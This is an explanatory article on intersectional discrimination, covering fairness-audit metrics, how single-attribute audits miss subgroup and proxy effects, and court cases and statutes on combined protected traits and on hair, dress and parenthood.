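# Intersectional discrimination in fairness audits: combinations of protected attributes, and traits such as hair and dress that matter only in combination

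## Protected attributes, fairness criteria and how traits combine

A fairness audit checks whether a procedure for making decisions about people, such as software that ranks job applicants, gives some groups worse results than others. The auditor groups people by a trait and compares a figure across the groups, such as the share who got an interview. Most audits take one trait at a time, comparing men with women and then Black applicants with white ones. That method can miss discrimination against people who have a particular combination of traits. The combination may be two traits that the law protects, as with Black women, or a protected trait and one that the law in many places leaves unprotected, as with a Black applicant's braids.

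A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that a law or a fairness criterion forbids as a ground for disadvantaging someone. Discrimination statutes list the protected attributes for employment, credit and housing. In other areas, someone has to choose them. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues write in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2020), a catalogue of the field's definitions, that this choice depends on the task and on the history of oppression in a place. Traits that are not on such a list, such as clothing, alma mater or job title, are unprotected attributes.

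### The basic fairness criteria

Take an employer whose software picks interviewees from 100 men and 100 women.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that groups receive the favourable outcome at equal rates. If the software picks 30% of the men, it must pick 30% of the women.

The equal error rates criterion compares two kinds of mistake across groups. The false negative rate is the share of capable applicants the software rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it picks. If 50 men and 50 women could do the job well, and the software rejects 10 of those men and 20 of those women, the false negative rates are 20% for men and 40% for women.

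Calibration applies to software that gives each applicant a probability of success. Of ten applicants with a score of 0.6, about six should turn out to do the job well, and this should hold for women and men separately.

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50% of men and 30% of women are selected, the ratio for women is 0.6.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose 60 of the men and 40 of the women could do the job. Software that picked exactly those 100 people would make no errors but would fail demographic parity by 20 points. The criteria also need different data. To compute error rates, an auditor must know how applicants would have performed, and an employer never learns that about the people it turned away. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same problem in lending, where only people who got a loan can show whether they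 repay. Demographic parity and the impact ratio need only the record of decisions, so combinations of traits are easiest to follow in selection rates.

The usual threshold for the impact ratio is four-fifths, or 0.8. It comes from guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), which enforces US employment discrimination law. A lower ratio for any race, sex or ethnic group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The rule does not mention combined groups such as Black women.

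The guidelines may be rescinded. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would not change Title VII itself, which has its own provision on practices that harm one group more than others. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains.

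### Subgroups and how many there are

The argument that examining one trait at a time is not enough to identify discrimination is decades older than fairness software. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made it in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), drawing on employment suits by Black women. She objected to a "single-axis framework" that defines sex discrimination by white women's experience and race discrimination by Black men's. She compared discrimination to traffic at a road junction, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, may hit a person standing in the middle. A Black woman may face discrimination much as a white woman does, much as a Black man does, or in both ways together. She may also face discrimination specifically against Black women, which is not the sum of the other two.

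A subgroup's disadvantage may or may not be the sum of the separate effects of race and sex. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023), a comparison of methods for making software fairer, has an example with four selection rates: 50% for white men, 40% for non-white men, 30% for white women and 20% for non-white women. The paper uses it to define the largest gap between any two subgroups, which here is 30 points. That gap is purely additive, because being non-white lowers the rate by ten points for either sex and being a woman lowers it by twenty points whatever her race. If the four subgroups are equally large, an audit by sex finds rates of 45% for men and 25% for women, and an audit by race finds 40% for white people and 30% for non-white people. Both audits find a disparity, though neither shows the full 30 points. If the rate for non-white women were 5% instead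 of 20%, they would be 45 points behind white men. The separate effects of race and sex would account for 30 of those points, and the interaction would be the remaining 15.

A subgroup is the set of people who share a given combination of attribute values, such as Black women or Black women over 40. The auditor has to choose the attributes beforehand. Kearns, Neel and colleagues observe in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) that otherwise a critic could accuse any imperfect classifier (software that sorts cases into yes and no) of unfairness to the "group" of everyone it got wrong.

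With *n* attributes of two values each, there are 2ⁿ full combinations, because each added attribute splits every existing subgroup in two. An auditor may also leave some attributes unspecified, for example by asking about Black women of any age. Each attribute then has three settings (one value, the other value, or unspecified), which gives 3ⁿ conjunctions. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023), in *Intersectional Fairness*, picture these as a cube. For race, sex and age, the 8 corners are the full combinations, the 12 edges are the groups with one attribute unspecified, the 6 faces are the groups with two unspecified, and the cube itself is the whole population, for a total of 27 (3³).

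| Two-valued attributes | Full combinations (2ⁿ) | All conjunctions (3ⁿ) | Average people per full combination, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | about 310 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | about 10 |

Real attributes have more than two values, so the number of combinations grows faster than it would with binary attributes. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) lists typical survey options: six for religion, seven for race, twenty for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. Taking one option from each of these four attributes alone gives 2,520 combinations. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) estimates that an audit in Europe may have to cover several thousand subgroups, and there is less data for each subgroup as their number grows.

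### Passing on each attribute and failing on the combinations

Could an auditor skip the combinations and rely on the single attributes? Kearns and colleagues answer with a small example. Race and sex each take two values, and the four subgroups are equally large. The classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. With 100 people in each subgroup, the acceptances look like this:

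| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Women | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier selects 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants. It therefore passes separate audits by sex and by race with a perfect impact ratio of 1.0, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man. Comparing error rates by sex or by race doesn't reveal the problem either. If half of each subgroup is qualified, the classifier rejects half of the qualified applicants of each sex and each race, but all of the qualified Black women.

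Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts that look fair on a map but favour one party. It can happen without anyone intending it, and they found milder violations of the same kind when they ran standard machine learning methods on real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites later experiments in which common methods for correcting unfairness often met the fairness constraint on each attribute but still violated it substantially on combinations.

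A group's selection rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the group, as Filippi and colleagues set out. In the example above, the men's 50% is half of 100% plus half of 0%. An average always lies between the lowest and highest figures that go into it, so if all the full combinations have the same rate, every larger group must have that rate too. However, equal rates across the larger groups do not guarantee equal rates across their subgroups, because very different figures can have the same average.

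### Braids: a gap inside one race

In the example of Kearns and colleagues both traits are protected, so an auditor with the usual records could find the problem by cross-tabulating them. That way out closes when one of the traits is unprotected. Many US states now protect braids by statute, but suppose an employer in a place with no such law. It has 800 applicants for a job in which hair plays no part. The employer selects as follows:

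| | Applicants | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with braids | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Black, without braids | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All Black applicants | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All white applicants, whatever their hair | 400 | 200 | 50% |

Outcomes show exact parity by race. Hairstyle isn't on any list of protected attributes that applies to this employer, so the auditor has no reason to look at it. Yet Black applicants with braids fare 20 points worse than Black applicants without them, an impact ratio of 0.67, which is well under four-fifths. Hairstyle makes no difference among white applicants.

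The selection rates by race are exactly equal only because half of the Black applicants wear braids. If 300 of the 400 wore braids, the employer would select 180 of the 400, or 45%, five points below the white rate of 50%. This gap would still pass the four-fifths rule. Whatever the split, the rate for Black applicants stays between 40% and 60%, so the impact ratio by race never falls below 0.8.

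An audit by hairstyle would find a disparity, but it would not reveal that the whole penalty fell on Black applicants. Suppose ten of the white applicants wore braids and the employer selected five of them. The employer would then have selected 85 of the 210 applicants with braids, about 40%, compared with 53% of everyone else. That gap would look like a rule against braids, regardless of the applicant's race.

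These figures don't explain why the gap exists. The Black applicants with braids may have had less experience, for example, so an auditor would have to compare applicants with similar files before calling the gap discrimination.

### Interaction, joint proxy and group marker

A trait that is harmless alone can matter in combination in several ways, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

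The braids example is an interaction because the effect of one trait depends on another. Braids lower a Black applicant's score by 20 points but don't change a white applicant's score. Adding one fixed number for being Black and another for wearing braids can't produce this pattern.

A joint proxy is a set of unprotected attributes that together reveal a protected one, though none does so well alone. A single attribute can also be a proxy, as a postcode is for ethnicity in a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, warn that developers may not know a proxy exists, especially when it arises only once the software combines several features. In a hypothetical town with two districts, north and south, and two schools, Hill and River, Black children from the north go to Hill and those from the south go to River.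 White children do the reverse. If these four groups are the same size, half the children in each district and each school are Black, so a child's race can't be predicted from district or school alone but can always be worked out from the two together.

Weerts and colleagues distinguish between whether a proxy can reveal a protected trait and whether the software uses that capacity. For example, a photograph of a face usually shows skin colour, but a program that processes the photograph may not use that information.

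A group marker is an unprotected attribute that people associate with a protected group. For example, a recruiter might see a headscarf in an application photograph, assume the applicant is Muslim and set the application aside. The recruiter is reacting to the association rather than the headscarf itself, so the effect is the same even if the applicant is not Muslim. A joint proxy requires a real statistical link between the features and the group, whereas a marker requires only that someone believes in such a link, or that this belief influenced the past decisions from which software learns.

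One case can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, braids are a group marker if a recruiter associates them with Black people, and there is also an interaction between braids and race if the recruiter marks down only Black applicants for wearing them.

These differences matter in practice because they affect the result of an audit by race. In the invented town, with 400 Black and 400 white applicants, the software has no access to race, but it selects 60% of the people with the "white" pairings of district and school and 40% of those with the "Black" pairings. An audit by district finds a selection rate of 50% for each district, and an audit by school finds the same for each school. An audit by race finds rates of 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.67, even if the auditor doesn't know which features the software combined. The audit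 by race detects the effect because the joint proxy sorts people by race.

The braids penalty falls within one race, so an audit by race averages the 40% and 60% rates into 50% before comparing groups and misses the gap. This cancellation requires some members of the group to do better than the comparison group and others to do worse. An audit by race can also miss a joint proxy if the software uses it against some Black applicants and in favour of others.

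When a trait is a group marker, such as a headscarf, the more likely problem is that averaging over the whole group dilutes the penalty. Suppose 100 of 500 Muslim applicants wear a headscarf, and a recruiter selects 30 of them and half of all other applicants. The selection rate for all Muslim applicants is then 46%, and the impact ratio by religion is 0.92. The audit passes because the other 400 Muslim applicants were not penalized, even though none of them gained anything to offset the loss.

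Auditing every combination of protected attributes detects the discrimination in Kearns and colleagues' example but generally not in the braids example. In their mathematical model, the auditor sees only protected attributes and may not even know that other attributes exist. The audit can still detect some of the effect if braids happen to be more common in one protected group. If 160 of the 200 Black applicants with braids are women, and the Black applicants are half women and half men, the employer selects 44% of the Black women and 56% of the Black men. That ratio is 0.79, just low enough to fail the four-fifths test. The auditor would learn that Black women do worse than Black men at this employer, but would have no record showing that hair was the reason.

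## Court cases about combinations of protected traits

Courts face the same averaging problem when they decide whom to compare with the plaintiff. If a Black woman accuses an employer of discrimination, the employer may point to white women and Black men whom it treated well. That evidence rebuts her claim only if the law does not recognize Black women as a separate group. American courts reached opposite conclusions on whether it does in 1976 and 1980, and the EU's highest court considered a version of the question in 2016.

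### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Five Black women sued General Motors (GM) and the United Automobile Workers union over layoffs at GM's assembly plant in St. Louis. Under the union contract's "last hired-first fired" rule, the workers with the shortest service lost their jobs first when business fell off. The rule applied regardless of race or sex, but the women argued that it carried past discrimination forward, because a woman could not build up seniority at a company that refused to hire her.

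The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit gives the fullest account of the facts in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970, GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where they could go home after nine hours without disrupting production. It cited state laws that limited women's hours and kept them away from moving machinery. Some women worked in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970, the plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It then hired 6 Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

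In January 1974, during a recession, the plant cut its workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs covered workers hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman at the plant except the janitor. Emma DeGraffenreid had applied in 1968, got a job in June 1973 and lost it seven months later. She said she would have applied in 1965 if GM had not discriminated. Seniority dating from that year would have protected her from the layoffs.

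Judge Harris Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri decided *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div* (1976) on the written filings. He first considered whether the plaintiffs could sue as Black women. He knew of no decision that treated Black women as a protected class, and he thought that combining race and sex would create a "super-remedy" that Congress never intended. He ruled that they could claim race discrimination, sex discrimination, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both".

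Wangelin then considered the sex and race claims separately. He ruled for GM on sex discrimination partly because it had employed women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so in his view the seniority rule could not be perpetuating past discrimination against women. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. Their employment was therefore not evidence of how GM treated Black women. Wangelin also relied on Missouri's restrictions on women's work, a 1973 settlement between GM and the EEOC about hiring women, and the weakness of the plaintiffs' statements that they had not applied earlier because they expected discrimination.

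Wangelin accepted that the women had a claim of race discrimination but dismissed it "without prejudice", which left them free to bring it again. Summaries of the case often state that GM defeated this claim by pointing to the Black men it employed, but he made no such finding. He suggested that the women join *Mosley v. General Motors*, a race suit already pending over GM's St. Louis facilities. Their lawyers objected that theirs was not purely a race case, and the judge in *Mosley* refused to merge the two suits. The *Mosley* plaintiffs won part of their case in 1980, but Crenshaw notes that the court there never considered the seniority system.

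The Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to Wangelin's reasoning, but it decided the appeal on other grounds and left open whether Black women could sue as a group. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977) that a neutral seniority system is lawful under Title VII even if it perpetuates discrimination from before the Act. That ruling defeated the challenge to the layoffs, though the appeals court revived part of the race claim. The case is famous for the refusal to combine race and sex, but after *Teamsters* even a judge who accepted Black women as a protected class would have had to reject the seniority argument.

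### The fear of endless protected classes

Wangelin also had a practical worry that treating Black women as a class of their own would lead to other new classes, "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", and open "the hackneyed Pandora's box". He added that Congress had not meant to give Black women "greater standing" than, for example, Black men.

He was right about the arithmetic, but it is less clear why it should trouble a court. A judge has to examine only the plaintiff's subgroup, whereas an auditor who wants to clear an employer of all intersectional discrimination has to examine every subgroup. A combined claim also brings no new people under the law's protection, because Title VII already covers every Black woman by race and by sex. It doesn't give her higher standing than a Black man, because he could bring a combined claim too.

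Crenshaw also found that courts applied the objection inconsistently. A white man who complains of "reverse discrimination" is usually making a combined claim too. If he had to argue race and sex separately, the employer could answer the race claim by pointing to white women and the sex claim by pointing to Black men. She found no case in which a court rejected a white man's claim because it combined the two. In her view, judges noticed the combination only when the plaintiff differed from a white male norm in two ways.

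### Jefferies v. Harris County

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), four years after Wangelin's ruling, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit accepted the kind of claim he had rejected. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had worked for a Texas non-profit since 1967 and had applied unsuccessfully for several promotions. In April 1974 it advertised two field representative jobs that a white woman and a Black man had previously held. Jefferies applied at once, then saw a form showing that a Black man, Eddie Jones, already held one of the posts in an acting capacity. According to her undisputed testimony, every job she had ever applied for there had gone to a man or to a woman who was not Black.

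The trial court considered race and sex separately and rejected both claims. It treated the fact that Jones was Black as evidence against race discrimination, and the fact that women held 16 of the 36 supervisory posts as evidence against sex discrimination. The court never addressed the plaintiff's third claim, that the organisation had discriminated against her as a Black woman.

How a court defines the plaintiff's group matters at two stages of a case like this. The plaintiff first has to show that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied and was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer must then give a lawful reason for rejecting her, and she can try to prove that the reason is a pretext, for instance by showing that the employer treated people outside her group better. Jones's promotion is evidence for the employer if the court counts him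 as a member of her group because he is Black, but it is evidence for her if the court defines her group as Black women.

The appeals court chose the second grouping. It held that fair treatment of Black men and white women is "irrelevant" to whether an employer discriminates against Black women. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the law would offer no remedy for discrimination aimed only at Black women. They also relied on the "or" in Title VII's list of race, colour, religion, sex "or" national origin, and on the House of Representatives' rejection of an amendment to insert "solely" before "sex". Finally, they pointed to the sex-plus doctrine, under which courts had already stopped employers from singling out married women or mothers of young children. The judges thought it would be odd to protect women singled out for being married but not women singled out for their race, which the statute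 itself lists.

Judge Randall, one of the three judges and the author of the opinion, disagreed in a footnote. She observed that the sex-plus cases all joined sex to a neutral factor, so they did not settle how to prove discrimination on two protected grounds at once, or whether evidence about white women and Black men still mattered. She wanted the trial court to consider those questions first, particularly since the employer had not filed a brief. Her caution has some procedural merit, but she offered no way for a Black woman to prove discrimination against Black women alone if the employer could always answer with figures about other people.

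The appeals court ruled that such discrimination is unlawful but did not decide whether Jefferies had experienced it. It sent this claim back to the trial court for new findings.

### Crenshaw's argument from the cases

Crenshaw compared *DeGraffenreid* with two cases in which courts made the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman challenged the company's promotion practices and asked to represent all its female employees. The court refused because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, which raised "serious doubts" that she could represent white women.

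That ruling also kept Moore from using her best evidence, the large gap between men and women. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held at least 70% of first-level supervisory posts at Hughes, while white women never held more than 3.3% and Black women never more than 2.2%. Moore could use only the figures for Black women, and the court narrowed these further to Black women with the right qualifications. It then observed that promoting two more Black women to supervisory posts would have brought them up to their expected number, and statistics can prove very little from so small a shortfall.

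In *Payne v. Travenol*, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical plant on behalf of all its Black workers. The court decided that their interests conflicted with those of Black men and limited the class to Black women. It then found extensive race discrimination at the plant and awarded the women back pay and seniority, but gave the men nothing. A dissenting appeals judge saw no reason for this, since the women's lawyers had already proved discrimination against the men.

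Crenshaw objects when a court treats Black women like white women, and also when it treats them as too different to represent anyone else. Her comparison with a road junction reconciles these seemingly inconsistent objections. Harm can come from any direction, so a court should look at what happened in the case before it. A rule that Black women are always the same as other women, or always different, will sometimes be wrong.

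She traces both mistakes to a "but for" test, which asks whether the plaintiff would have fared better but for her race, or but for her sex. The test suits people with one disadvantage. Crenshaw pictures a basement in which disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom. A hatch in the ceiling lets out anyone who would be upstairs but for a single factor, and only the people at the top can reach it. If an employer rejects a Black woman but would also have rejected a white woman or a Black man, for different reasons, changing one trait at a time can't show discrimination. That is a harder case than *Jefferies*, where changing either trait might have helped.

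### Parris v. Trinity College Dublin

The European case concerned David Parris, a retired academic who wanted his partner to receive a survivor's pension from the Trinity College scheme. According to the law firm William Fry, the scheme paid nothing to a spouse or civil partner if the member had married or entered the partnership after turning 60 or after retiring. Parris turned 60 in April 2006. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, reports that he and his partner of 30 years formed a civil partnership in the UK in 2009. Irish law did not recognise it until January 2011, after he had retired.

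Same-sex couples could not enter a civil partnership in Ireland before 2011, so the rule affected four groups of employees as follows:

| | Born before 1951 | Born later |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | Could marry before 60 | Could marry before 60 |
| Gay | Had no way to meet the rule under Irish law | Could form a civil partnership before 60 |

Parris claimed discrimination based on sexual orientation, age, and the two together. He lost before Ireland's Equality Tribunal and appealed to the Labour Court, which referred the questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2016). The Court of Justice rejected all three claims. On sexual orientation, it held that EU law leaves marital status and the benefits that depend on it to member states, so Ireland did not have to backdate its recognition of civil partnerships. On age, it relied on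 an exception in the EU's employment equality directive that lets pension schemes set age limits. On the combined claim, it held that where neither ground alone established discrimination, there was "no new category of discrimination resulting from the combination" of grounds, as quoted by the trade union law firm Thompsons.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had reached the opposite conclusion. FLAC, an Irish legal rights organisation, reports her view that the rule put gay employees, particularly those born before 1951, at a systemic disadvantage. The court accepted that discrimination can rest on several grounds, but it required a claimant to establish discrimination on at least one of them separately.

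The ruling in *Parris* goes further than the mistake in *Jefferies*, where the trial court looked at race and sex separately and thought it saw no unequal treatment. In *Parris* the court did see a difference in treatment by age, but an exception excused it. The combined claim raised the new question of whether two exceptions, each written with one ground in mind, should excuse a rule that some people could never have satisfied. The court avoided this question by requiring a breach on one ground first. *Intersectional discrimination and EU law* (Howard, 2024) describes the judgment more cautiously, as one that "seems to have rejected" combined claims.

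### Statutes that recognise combinations

Some legislatures have written combinations into the law, as Canada did in 1998. Section 3.1 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, which binds federally regulated employers and service providers, covers practices based on one or more prohibited grounds "or on the effect of a combination" of them. Because the section covers effects, it suits challenges to neutral rules like the one in *Parris*.

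The UK Parliament passed a narrower provision in section 14 of the Equality Act 2010. It covers combinations of exactly two protected characteristics, and the claimant need not prove discrimination on each one separately. It applies only to direct discrimination, so it would not cover a neutral pension rule. The government announced in 2011 that it would not bring the section into force, and the section is still not in force. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised stronger protection against "dual discrimination". In April 2025 the Labour government asked for evidence on the subject while preparing an Equality (Race and Disability) Bill.

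California's SB 1137, which took effect in January 2025, amended the state's civil rights, education and employment statutes to cover any combination of two or more of the characteristics they list.

Howard notes that the EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 explicitly includes intersectional discrimination. The directive defines this as discrimination based on a combination of sex and any other ground that EU equality law protects. Member states had until June 2026 to write it into national law. The directive would not have helped Parris, whose claim combined age and sexual orientation, not sex. It also does not require employers to collect data on grounds other than sex, so their mandatory pay reports need not contain figures for, say, women of a particular ethnic group.

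All four laws combine only listed grounds. Where hairstyle is not protected, they do not help an applicant whom an employer penalises for being Black and wearing braids. The applicant has to argue that the penalty is race discrimination in itself.

### How far case reports reach

A judge's written reasons set out the comparison that decided a claim, so a reader can check where a rule fails a claimant, as with the cushion-room jobs in St. Louis or the promotion of Eddie Jones. They don't show how often employers discriminate in this way, because courts see only people who sue and many disputes settle before a judge writes anything. Crenshaw called her review "cursory" and chose her three cases to illustrate a problem. Courts differed even in those years, and she cites one that declined to rule that a Black woman could never represent both Black employees and women. Estimating how common the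 problem is requires data on many decisions, including those that nobody challenged.

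## Court cases and statutes about hair, dress and other unprotected traits

Few discrimination statutes list hair, dress or parenthood. If an employer rejects a woman because she has small children, or a Black man because he wears locs (dreadlocks), the applicant has to connect that trait to one that the statute lists. The US Supreme Court accepted such a connection in a 1971 case about mothers.

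### Phillips v. Martin Marietta

In 1966 Ida Phillips sought a job as an assembly trainee at the Martin Marietta Corporation. The company told her that it was not accepting applications from women with pre-school children, although it employed men with children of that age. The lower courts ruled for the company because women as a whole did well there, making up 70–75% of applicants for the job and 75–80% of those who got it. The US government's brief, *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae*, quotes the appeals court's reasoning that there was no discrimination against women as a whole, only a "two-pronged" qualification that ruled out women with young children.

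The lower courts had in effect run a single-attribute audit, and the company passed it easily. At the midpoint of both ranges, a woman had about 1.3 times a man's chance of getting the job. The U.S. Supreme Court set the judgment aside in a short unsigned opinion. It compared Phillips with fathers of young children:

| | No pre-school children | Pre-school children |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Could apply | Could apply |
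| Women | Could apply | Could not apply |

The outcome of the case depends on which groups are compared. A comparison of all women with all men shows no shortfall, because the women without young children make up for the mothers. The company treats mothers differently from other women, but that difference is based on having children, which Title VII does not list. Only the comparison of mothers with fathers isolates sex, because both groups have young children, and the company treats them differently.

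This is the sex-plus discrimination that the judges in *Jefferies* cited, in which an employer treats members of one sex worse when they also have another trait. It is an interaction, like the braids penalty that applied only to Black applicants.

The company still had a possible defence, because Title VII lets an employer use sex as a criterion where it is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the business reasonably needs it. The Court thought family obligations could arguably qualify, if the company proved that they affected women's work more than men's. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but not with this suggestion. He wrote that an employer may require every parent to arrange childcare and meet the same standards, but may not rely on "ancient canards about the proper role of women".

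### Which traits can be a "plus"

Taken literally, the comparison in *Phillips* would forbid almost every dress code with separate rules for men and women. Courts avoided that result by limiting which traits count.

The leading case is *Willingham v. Macon Telegraph* (1975). The opinions in a later case about locs, the Eleventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2017), recount its facts. An employer required men to keep their hair above the shoulder but let women wear theirs at any length, because it associated long-haired men with the counterculture. A man with long hair was denied a job that a woman with the same hair could have had. This fits the *Phillips* pattern exactly, but the Fifth Circuit ruled for the employer. It held that a distinction between men and women matters under Title VII only if it involves an immutable or protected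 characteristic, and hair length does not qualify because hair can be cut.

In *Rogers v. American Airlines, Inc* (1981), Judge Sofaer explained why courts treat mothers and long-haired men differently. He reasoned that a grooming rule has "at most a negligible effect on employment opportunity", whereas marrying and having children are fundamental rights. The plus trait must therefore be one that a person can't change or that the law already treats as important. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal court in Washington, D.C., added that a plaintiff may combine only one further trait with the first, to keep claims from multiplying indefinitely.

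None of these limits appears in the text of Title VII, which forbids treating an individual worse "because of such individual's" sex. The man in *Willingham* was treated worse for that reason. The judges decided that his loss was too trivial for the statute to cover, and they expressed this as a rule about which traits a person can change.

The Supreme Court put that reasoning in doubt in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins failed to make partner at an accounting firm after one partner called her "macho" and another advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely, wear make-up and have her hair styled. Although she could have followed this advice, the Court treated the remarks as evidence of sex discrimination because the firm was judging her against a stereotype of women.

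*Jespersen v. Harrah's Operating Co.* (2006) concerned whether that ruling applied to written grooming codes. Darlene Jespersen had tended bar at a Harrah's casino in Reno for about twenty years when the company began to require women to wear make-up. Men could not wear make-up and had to keep their hair short. Jespersen refused to wear make-up and lost her job. The Ninth Circuit ruled against her 7–4. It asked whether the code as a whole burdened women more than men, and found that she had offered no evidence of how much money and time make-up required. It also found no sign that the casino had adopted the code to enforce a stereotype.

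The dissenting judges thought it obvious that putting on make-up takes time and money. The majority's method is also weak because it weighs the total burden on each sex, which lets a code offset a heavy rule for women with a different rule for men. Requiring men to cut their hair does not help a woman who finds make-up intolerable.

### Rogers v. American Airlines

Unlike sex-specific codes, the rule in *Rogers* did not mention a protected attribute. American Airlines barred employees in certain jobs from wearing all-braided hairstyles, whatever their race or sex. The plaintiff, a Black woman who greeted passengers and issued boarding passes, wore her hair in cornrows. She argued that the ban discriminated against her as a woman and, more specifically, as a Black woman. She said cornrows were part of the "cultural and historical essence of Black American women" and compared them to the Afro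 as Malcolm X had spoken of it.

Sofaer dismissed most of the case before trial. He rejected the sex claim because the ban covered men too, and some men had hair long enough to braid. On race, he noted that the plaintiff had not alleged that braids were worn only, or even mainly, by Black people. He added that, according to the airline, she first came to work in cornrows soon after a white actress had made them popular in the film *10*.

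However, Sofaer based the ruling mainly on braids being an "easily changed characteristic". He accepted that banning the Afro might be unlawful because an Afro is how the hair grows, whereas braids come from "artifice". He therefore thought an employer could ban braids even if people associated them with one race. He relied on an earlier decision that let an employer forbid its Mexican-American staff to speak Spanish at work.

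The airline had offered a compromise that let the plaintiff keep her braids if she pinned them into a bun and covered it with a hairpiece during working hours. She said the hairpiece gave her severe headaches, and Sofaer replied that a "larger hairpiece would seem in order".

Sofaer let one part of the suit proceed. The plaintiff alleged that the airline enforced the rule unevenly and had applied it to her because she was Black, which would be discrimination even if the rule itself was neutral.

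*Intersectional Bias and the Courts*, a history of the case, criticises Judge Sofaer for treating race and sex as wholly separate claims, although the plaintiff had relied on how they worked together. This affected the outcome, because he compared the ban's treatment of her with that of men with long hair for the sex claim and white women in braids for the race claim, and never considered whether the ban fell mainly on Black women. Greene (2011), in *Black Women Can't Have Blonde Hair ... in the Workplace*, reports a similar criticism by the legal scholar Paulette Caldwell. However, the judge had little evidence to consider, because the complaint contained no figures on who wore braids.

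### EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions

Thirty years later the EEOC brought a better-prepared case. In May 2010 Chastity Jones, a Black woman, applied to a claims-processing company in Mobile, Alabama, for a job answering customers' calls. She came to the interview in a business suit, with her hair in short locs, and got the job. The human resources manager then noticed the locs and told her the company could not hire her with them. "They tend to get messy," the manager explained, "although I'm not saying yours are". Jones would not cut them off, and the company withdrew its offer. Its written policy asked for a businesslike image and banned "excessive hairstyles", but did not mention locs.

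The EEOC sued on her behalf. It filled the gap in *Rogers* by alleging that Black people wear locs more often than others, that locs suit the texture of Black hair, and that such hair has long been stereotyped as unprofessional. The trial court dismissed the complaint without hearing evidence. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* records that a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, upheld the dismissal in 2016. The panel held that Title VII protects people's "immutable characteristics, but not their cultural practices".

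In December 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case. Judge Adalberto Jordan, who had sat on the panel, wrote an opinion defending the ruling. Judge Beverly Martin wrote a dissent, joined by two colleagues.

They first disagreed about what "immutable" means. If it means that a person cannot change the trait, no hairstyle qualifies, not even an Afro. But in *Jenkins v. Blue Cross* (1976), another appeals court had accepted the claim of a woman who lost a promotion over her Afro. Jordan reconciled that definition with *Jenkins* by distinguishing between altering a trait and masking it. A woman can straighten her hair for years, but it will grow back as it was, so its texture is immutable. He read the EEOC's complaint as treating locs as a way of styling that texture.

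Martin called the distinction "nonsense". The plaintiff in *Jenkins* had worked for her employer for three years without trouble before she chose to wear an Afro. In Martin's reading, she won because her supervisor's objection to the Afro expressed an objection to her race. The EEOC had also alleged that locs can form in Black hair without manipulation, which would make them as natural as an Afro.

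The more basic disagreement was about the role of immutability. *Willingham* had used the term to explain why the law protects race, which people cannot change. Martin argued that the panel had turned this explanation into a test of which evidence counts, so that an employer could reject people for any sign of their race that they could remove. In her view, if an employer cites a racial marker as its reason, race "probably had something to do with it", whether the marker is skin or hair.

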